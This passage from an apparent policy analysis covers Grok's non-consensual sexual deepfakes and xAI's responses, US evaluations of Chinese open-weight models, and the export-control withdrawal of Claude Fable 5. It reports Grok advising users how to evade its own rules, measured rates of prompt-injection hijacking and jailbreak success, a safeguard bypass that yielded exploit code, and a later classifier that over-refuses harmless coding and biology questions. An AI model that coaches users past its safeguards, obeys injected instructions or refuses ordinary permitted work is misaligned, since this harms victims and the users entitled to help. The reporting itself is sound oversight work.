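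These estimates mostly cover images posted on X. AI Forensics also recovered 800 items made on Grok's separate website and app, and almost a tenth showed very young, photorealistic people in sexual activity. The recovered items are not a random sample, so that share may not hold for everything users made there.

### What xAI changed, and what came before each change

On 2 January French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors as "manifestly illegal". That day Musk posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini, and xAI was answering journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". On 5 January Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the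 end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*).

The table sets out the changes that followed.

| Date | Change | Pressure shortly before | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can get images from Grok's account on X | Press coverage, the French referral, the Commission's order, Ofcom's deadline that day | Anyone can still use the edit button on X, or Grok's app and website |
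| 14 January | X says Grok will no longer put real people in revealing clothing | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, Ofcom's formal investigation, a Californian investigation announced that day | Verified X users, and people using the app or website, can still make such images |
| 20 January | Date by which xAI later told a Dutch court it had strict safeguards | A block in the Philippines | A Dutch charity makes a sexualised video of a real person in March |
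| 19 March | Only subscribers can make images on the app and website | American lawsuits, a hearing in the Dutch case | Subscribers keep the tools |
| By October | People with British internet addresses cannot make or view pornographic images on the separate Grok service | Talks with Ofcom | People elsewhere are unaffected |

Charging for image generation reduced the number of people who could misuse it and made them easier to identify. It also gave people who wanted sexualised images a reason to subscribe. Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, and Virginia accused Musk's companies of profiting from them. Virginia alleges in its complaint that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, but no court has ruled on that claim.

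### Publicity or law?

The order of events alone can't show which pressure worked, because journalists, ministers and regulators were all pressing xAI in the same fortnight. Publicity started the process. Ofcom said it was responding to "deeply concerning reports", which were easy to write because Grok posted the images publicly. But scattered press reports since May had not stopped xAI from adding the edit button.

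X's treatment of two governments suggests that legal power mattered. X answered Ofcom by the deadline of 9 January. On the same day the Japanese government summoned X's subsidiary in Tokyo, asked for improvements and handed over written questions. A week later the government still had no reply. Ofcom can fine companies that fail to answer its formal requests for information, whereas Japan's AI law relies on voluntary cooperation and sets no penalties.

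X applied the mid-January change only in places where such images are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). This also suggests that X was responding more to legal risk than to reputational damage. Avoiding legal action required removing the function only where the law applied, whereas a company worried mainly about its reputation would have had reason to remove it everywhere, since a woman digitally undressed by a user in a permissive country could complain just as loudly.

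The separate Grok service is a partial counterexample. Ofcom said in October that gaps in the Online Safety Act had prevented it from investigating images made there, yet xAI had restricted the service in January after talks with the regulator. Ofcom seems to have achieved by persuasion what it could not order. However, it was already investigating X, which belonged to the same group, and could fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, so xAI had good reason to cooperate.

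### The blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, calling non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia followed on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. After the first two blocks, and within four days of Indonesia's announcement, X promised to stop Grok from undressing real people.

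The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI committed to removing specific tools. Malaysia restored access after 12 days, once X had announced more safety measures, and Indonesia did so after 22. The governments used the blocks as leverage to obtain commitments far sooner than regulators elsewhere reached decisions. But later tests found that Grok still produced the images. By then people in all three countries could use it again, and a government that wanted better safeguards would have had to start over.

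The blocks were also easy to get around, because people could use a virtual private network to connect through another country. Tests in 2009 and 2010 found that Indonesian filtering was inconsistent between providers, though it may have improved since. Even a perfect block would not have protected Indonesian women from users abroad, who could still copy their photographs from X and ask Grok to undress them. The blocks cut off everyone who used Grok for homework or translation, too. An order that made xAI withdraw the tool worldwide, like the order covering Claude Fable 5, would have protected people outside the country that issued it.

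Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court, without blocking Grok, ordered xAI to stop producing sexual images of people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance. The order can therefore cover users abroad, because it depends partly on where the person in the picture lives instead of where the user is. Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI can comply only by withdrawing the function everywhere, because Grok doesn't check where people in photographs live.

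That is the claimant's interpretation of the judgment, which has limits. Jahangir reports that the court found it had no jurisdiction over harm from generated images of fictitious people outside the Netherlands. The penalty is capped at €10 million, which xAI would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. PPC Land says the cap applies to each of the three companies, for a total of €30 million.

### Did the restrictions hold?

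Outsiders kept testing Grok after xAI said it had fixed the fault:

- In February Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented.
- On 9 March Offlimits uploaded one photograph of a real person and obtained a sexualised video, without Grok checking for consent. On the same day the companies wrote to Offlimits denying that this was possible, and the court relied on the contradiction in its ruling.
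- In mid-April further reporting found that Grok could still make such content, according to Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes*.
- In June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website. Guides to evading the restrictions were publicly available, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports.

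Investigators working for Virginia's attorney general also said that Grok sometimes advised users on how to get round its own rules.

A successful attempt proves that the safeguards can fail, but not that people were still making images at January's rate. The total probably fell a great deal, because fewer people could use the tools and Grok refused more requests. Irish police had 200 investigations into Grok images by 14 January and 244 by 3 March, so most of their cases had arrived in the first weeks. This is only weak evidence of a fall, because police cases lag behind offences and many victims never find out.

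xAI told the Dutch court that it could not stop all abuse and should not pay for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes. The argument has some force, since people do find ways around safeguards on every image generator. But few users needed any skill to defeat Grok's in December. The court held that xAI, which designs and controls the tool, was the right party to prevent the images whoever typed the request.

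### What the investigations had decided by December 2026

Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January. When X announced its new limits, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but continued investigating. Nine months later, on 14 October, it had gathered its evidence and was still considering whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X has, it must send the company a provisional decision and give it a full chance to reply before making a final one. In serious cases, Ofcom can then ask a court to order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw from X, or internet providers to block it.

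The investigation did lead X to fix one problem, which was that accounts without age checks could still reach some pornography on the site. This problem was less conspicuous than the deepfakes, and Ofcom found it by using its legal powers to demand information.

Regulators elsewhere made uneven progress. The European Commission began proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act in January, and these were still unresolved on 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Commission had fined X €120 million over other matters in December 2025, but it has not fined X over Grok, judging by the list of fines in Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law.

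In France, Musk ignored a summons for questioning on 20 April. Prosecutors then handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk and the companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Biometric Update reports that the US Justice Department declined to help the French. Britain also faced American opposition. When Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said a ban on X was possible, a member of Congress called for sanctions against Britain if the ban went ahead.

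Legislatures acted faster than some regulators. Minnesota banned undressing apps from 1 August, with fines of $500,000, and xAI failed to get a court to block the law (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). An EU ban prompted by Grok took effect on 2 December. Victims have also gone to court. Jess Asato, a British MP, wants the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). xAI denies liability and argues that obviously fictitious images cannot breach anyone's privacy.

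### A developer that does not mind being blamed

Musk called the British government "fascist" and said it wanted an excuse for censorship. In May he responded to the French prosecutors with a string of insults. He could give his account to millions of followers on his own network without an editor checking it, and he did not need the goodwill of a board or press office that disagreed with him. He gave little sign of the concern for reputation that Fisse and Braithwaite found among managers.

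xAI may have been worried in private despite its public defiance. It made changes, and in November it said that sexual content involving minors and explicit images made without consent had "no place on X or in Grok". But evidence that customers or investors punished the company is hard to find. An estimated 83.5 million people used Grok each month at the end of 2025, according to Vergnolle, but that figure mostly predates the scandal. There is also no good public evidence that advertisers left X over the images. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February, a few weeks into the scandal, but because Musk ran both companies, the purchase is weak evidence of what an independent investor would have paid.

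In its stock market listing documents, SpaceX warned investors of legal risks connected with Grok, which it put at more than €460 million, Clubic reports. That is at least 15 times the maximum Dutch penalties. The figure covers expected or possible legal costs, not lost business.

In March, French prosecutors told American authorities that someone might have orchestrated the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. They have not proved this. If notoriety attracts more business than it drives away, R in the deterrence inequality is negative, and a higher chance of exposure makes early release more attractive. For example, if exposure would bring the hypothetical developer $100 million of extra business, a 30 per cent chance of exposure would raise the value of releasing early from $400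 million to $430 million. A 90 per cent chance would raise it to $490 million. In that situation, only a fine or an order could change the developer's decision.

When a developer doesn't care about its reputation, a regulator can turn to companies that do, as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission did with online marketplaces. In January 2026, campaigners and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. The European Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta to check their services for apps that the new EU ban covers.

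Few faults in an AI model are as easy to prove as this one. Grok posted the pictures under its own name, often just below the request, and victims could recognise themselves without expert help. A model that gives someone useful advice on making a pathogen leaves no such public record. Even so, condemnation came only after Grok had made hundreds of thousands of images, and deleting a picture does not remove the copies.

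British law already required X to reassess its risks before any significant change to its service, and Ofcom is examining how it did so. The EU's Digital Services Act also required yearly reports on the platform's risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside tester could probably have found the fault in minutes by using the edit button on one photograph, but xAI did not need anyone's approval to launch the feature.

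## Government warnings about Chinese open-weight models

Regulators could fine xAI or block Grok in their own countries, but American officials have much less power over the Chinese companies that make the most capable open-weight models. Since September 2025, CAISI has tested several of these models and published results that name the developers, but American companies have kept adopting the models.

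### The DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that later got an F in the AI Safety Index, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and some private.

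DeepSeek did worst on security. In a test of "agent hijacking" by prompt injection, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to obey the hidden instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. V3.1 sent the phishing emails in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

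The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less to run. DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

AISI leaves readers to judge its results, but Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, judged the report's results for them in its announcement. He called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and said that "American AI dominates" and that the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This was shaming in Yadin's sense, aimed at a country's whole industry as much as at one company.

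### Later evaluations

CAISI's reports from 2026 are drier and less one-sided. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school testing. CAISI treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

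That average combines very different results across subjects. V4 scored 96 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 99 per cent, but only 32 per cent on hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent. V4 was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, so the cost advantage that CAISI had found for an American model in 2025 had mostly gone.

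CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes the model's security as mixed. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did and never refused to help an agent write software exploits. But none of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded against it.

### What users did

By the time of the first warning, DeepSeek's downloads had already risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. Downloads of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, had risen by 135 per cent, CryptoRank reports. The later figures measure other things:

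- In the month after its release in November 2025, people downloaded Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking only a tenth as often as they had downloaded R1 in its first month, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss, as CAISI found.
- By March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission.
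- GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, before CAISI published its assessment (Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*).
- In August 2026, 60 per cent of American usage on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, reports Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. Chinese models therefore had more than 30 per cent of the total.

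Download counts don't measure use, since one download can serve a million customers or sit unused. OpenRouter's figures omit companies that run a model on their own machines, though its customers may be unusually price-sensitive. None of these figures compares use of the same model just before and just after CAISI named it.

Adoption continued after the warnings, but they may still have slowed it. Suppose that use of Chinese models doubled in the year after a warning, but would have grown to two and a half times its original level without it. The warning would then have cut use by a fifth, even though a graph would show only a steep rise. Johnson could measure the effect of OSHA's press releases because similar workplaces fell on either side of a cutoff. CAISI's warnings reached everyone at once, while the models were improving and the whole market was growing. Kimi K2 Thinking's slow start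 might even be a sign that the DeepSeek warning had discouraged people from using Chinese models, although R1 benefited from its novelty and gpt-oss from OpenAI's name.

A warning can also change how people use a model without changing how many use it. A company that read about hijacking might keep DeepSeek for summarising documents and stop giving it access to email. That would improve safety without affecting download counts.

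### Why American companies chose them

The best evidence about buyers' reasons comes from a 20 November report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). Over seven months, they obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their account of the models' attractions is more credible because they want fewer companies to use Chinese models.

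Low prices were a major attraction of the Chinese models. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. But a low price per token can mislead, because one model may use far more tokens than another to finish the same job. When CAISI compared the cost of whole tasks, V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41 per cent more expensive.

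Companies also wanted to adapt the models. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Quality mattered too, but buyers didn't need the best model for routine work, where a lag of eight months hardly matters. DoorDash sent difficult code reviews to an American frontier model and routine ones to Kimi K2.6, and said this worked better and cost less than its old arrangement (OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*).

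### Buyers who can live with the fault

Hijacking harms the company that uses the model, so judging by the share price studies, it should drive customers away. But a customer can weigh that harm against the saving. A hypothetical company that spends $3 million a year on an American model would save $2.9 million by switching to a Chinese one at a thirtieth of the price. If a successful hijacking would cost it $10 million, the Chinese model would have to raise the yearly chance of one by 29 percentage points before the American model became the better buy. If the Chinese model cost half as much as the American one, the figure would be 15 points.

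Customers can also reduce the risk themselves. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all of the model's output as untrusted, checks the model's files for tampering, and uses several overlapping safeguards. Uren found this reassuring and thought the chairmen's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies said in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies and utilities will always ignore security in pursuit of a lower initial cost.

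Both could be right about different companies. But DoorDash's precautions and purchasing decisions do not protect third parties from a criminal who downloads the same model to attack them.

### Developers whose supporters are elsewhere

DeepSeek and Z.ai are well-known companies with reputations to lose, unlike the untraceable sellers of exploding drills. But the people whose opinions matter most to them are mainly in China, and an American finding that a model repeats Communist Party positions will not embarrass its maker there. The House chairmen report that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds help the leading developers bear heavy losses.

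Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By 17 July, the day CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2, the company was worth $65 billion, although it is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it.

A developer loses no money when an American who downloaded its weights for free deletes them, so R in the deterrence inequality is close to zero for that user. This may be changing, since the chairmen say some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A developer that starts charging American companies will have more to lose from their distrust.

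Chinese developers care to some extent about safety and about looking safe. In August 2026 Z.ai said that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). CAISI's public criticism of DeepSeek for being easy to hijack may have contributed to GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, but it may equally have had no effect, because every developer has commercial reasons to fix the problem.

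### A critic with an interest

CAISI is the American AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Readers in the United States or abroad could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would announce an equally bad result for OpenAI in the same tone, and Lutnick's remarks made it easy to suspect that it would not.

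Other American criticism has also mixed safety with commerce. An earlier House report on DeepSeek cited testimony in which OpenAI, a direct competitor, accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* mocked the complaint because OpenAI had taken other people's content without permission. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese developers of training on American models' outputs to copy them on an industrial scale, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). When an American order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies became public in October, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry objected to "the politicization of science, technology and trade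 issues", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

An interested critic can still be right, so the method matters more than the motive. There are three main points of dispute.

The cost finding was the weakest part of CAISI's 2025 evaluation. Cybernews pointed out that it compared DeepSeek's very large V3.1 with a single small American model, GPT-5-mini. CAISI replied that the two performed similarly, which is a fair basis for comparing costs. CryptoRank added that the calculation used the prices of the developers' online services and ignored users who run DeepSeek on their own machines. In 2026 CAISI explained in detail how it chose its American reference model, and published the result even though it favoured DeepSeek.

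On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI put the gap at eight months. CAISI replied that it had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing any results, and that the set included non-public tests that nobody could have trained on. This is a good answer to a charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't settle which benchmarks matter to a given buyer.

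CAISI also ran its security tests under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers provide to the public. GLM-5.2 might have done better on Z.ai's own service, and CAISI acknowledged that results there could differ, especially on security. But a company that downloads the weights gets the model CAISI tested, and an attacker who downloads them can remove the remaining safeguards.

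CAISI's findings are more credible when a tester with less at stake agrees with them. Britain's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, which matches CAISI's earlier conclusion about the model's hacking ability. Open weights make such checks easier because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests. The hijacking benchmark is private, so outsiders have to take more of that result on trust.

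### Copies nobody can recall

xAI could restrict Grok after its release because people used it through the company's own services. A developer that publishes weights gives up that control. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), which lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. If the company apologised tomorrow and deleted its own files, every existing copy would still work. A court order to a site such as Hugging Face could stop new downloads there, but it could not reach copies on private servers either.

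Built-in safeguards offer little protection after release. The House chairmen estimate that stripping them from the latest Z.ai model would cost a few thousand dollars of computing time. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI also recognises benefits, including that no provider can change or shut down a model that a company depends on. For the same reason, a released model cannot be recalled.

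Once a model's weights are public, blame or a stop order can influence only future releases. CAISI published its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the weights came out, and on GLM-5.2 after 31 days. Even a persuasive warning would have come too late to prevent either model from spreading.

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. They could run only a few tests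 because of how the model was hosted, and they did not ask Moonshot to withhold the weights.

GLM-5.3 was a harder case. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that, according to Anthropic, the model produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but NIST also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cybersecurity, about four months behind the American leaders. So within about five months of Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public, anyone could download a model close to it in cyber ability. Z.ai alone decided that two weeks of extra testing was enough.

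China's government is the one best placed to stop such a release in time. The House chairmen say it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, though its reasons might have little to do with safety.

### Bans on government devices and in federal contracts

Other governments can still control what their own staff and suppliers use.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it leaves untouched |
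|---|---|---|
| Device bans from early 2025, by the US Navy, NASA, several states and South Korean ministries, among others | Officials using government equipment | Private use |
| US Department of Homeland Security order, signed in July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies, including products they buy that contain DeepSeek | Private use, military and intelligence systems, other Chinese developers |
| Ban proposed by the House chairmen in November 2026 | Federal agencies, contractors doing federal work, and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure | Most other private use, and users abroad |

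The order took effect on 24 July, but the department made it public only on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. For nearly three months, it could not serve as a warning to private companies or embarrass DeepSeek. Agencies with a critical need could apply for an exception. Private businesses and individuals remain free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

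Much of the department's reasoning concerned users' data. It said DeepSeek stores this data in China, where the authorities have wide powers to obtain it (NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*). That is a sound reason to keep civil servants off DeepSeek's app, but it applies much less to an American company that runs the weights on its own servers. However, the department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware.

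Banning a model from government computers does not stop others from misusing it. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025. In September and October 2026 an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The ministries' block was not meant to prevent such attacks and could not have done so.

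Procurement rules have more influence than warnings over American companies that want government business. The House chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Congress warned about Huawei in 2012, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to replace it. An AI model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because a company can modify it, rename it and build it into another product. The chairmen want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product, so that contractors can tell whether they are complying. They also want an American open-weight programme, because a ban is hard to sustain if buyers have no affordable alternative.

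Pressure on users has had at least one result. Cursor had been named in a congressional inquiry. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The prospect of a ban gave it a commercial reason to switch. It also had an alternative in Grok, whose developer, SpaceX, had bought Cursor in August.

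## Orders to withdraw a model: Claude Fable 5 and the European Union's powers

On 12 June 2026, American officials used export law to take an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, out of circulation in a single evening. They could not do the same to DeepSeek's or Z.ai's models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

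### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few approved organisations for defensive security work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

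On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

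Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m., three days after its launch. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

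### How serious was the fault?

Anthropic objected the same night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the method was narrow, the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. It argued that if regulators applied this standard to everyone, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

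Security experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports their fear that American companies would stop building tools that help defenders find and fix flaws. Anthropic had given Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked the model only what an ordinary defender would ask.

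The government never published its reasons, so its side comes from officials and allies. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that Dario Amodei had refused the administration's requests, that it had then acted reluctantly, and that it hoped Fable 5 would return as soon as possible (Fortune (2026)). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort". Another source told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the fault or pausing access. An official added that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

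That last point is a better argument than the critics allowed. Haiku 4.5 could reproduce what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it could not match Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous, and a first demonstration may not reveal everything the gap lets through. Officials who saw a working bypass on Thursday night could not know what else it would allow.

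Further testing could settle that question, and the results favoured Anthropic. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the original and improved safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI had no power to restrict the model, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for its view before Lutnick sent the letter.

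Some critics suspected that the Fable 5 order was motivated by an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the administration. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the Fable 5 order. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6 later that month, which suggests that Anthropic was not the only target. But this was a request made before the launch, rather than an order issued afterwards, as in Anthropic's case.

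Anthropic's marketing may have contributed to the order to withdraw Fable 5. The company had held back the first Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and it promoted Fable 5 partly for its safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Advertising a model's dangers may win a developer customers, but it also gives officials a reason to act.

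### The terms of Fable 5's return

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, but kept the controls on Fable 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 from 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request the classifier blocks. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine programming. Within days users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

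Anthropic also made promises about later models:

- Government testers would get earlier access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards and help from Anthropic's staff.
- The company would quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
- It would set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power.
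- It would work with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security.

Anthropic had already begun drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft rates a bypass on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two criteria. If officials and developers had agreed on such a scale in May, they could have argued in June about the finding's score rather than about whether the other side was serious.

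Lutnick's letter of 30 June described Anthropic's commitments in three short phrases and reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke them or circumstances changed. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments also remained undisclosed, so another developer could not copy them to avoid a similar order.

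### A fast order with hidden criteria

The order was far more effective than publicity at stopping a product. Peloton held out for 18 days after the Consumer Product Safety Commission's public warning. Anthropic said the government was wrong but shut the models down within hours, because export controls carry criminal penalties.

The order was also much too broad for its purpose. Officials were worried about hackers and foreign intelligence services, but the controls covered every foreign national and, in practice, everyone. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The 26 June exemption, which let selected defenders use the model while most users remained blocked, shows that the department could write a narrower order. An order limited to the model's cybersecurity functions might have been narrower still, if Anthropic could have switched those off separately.

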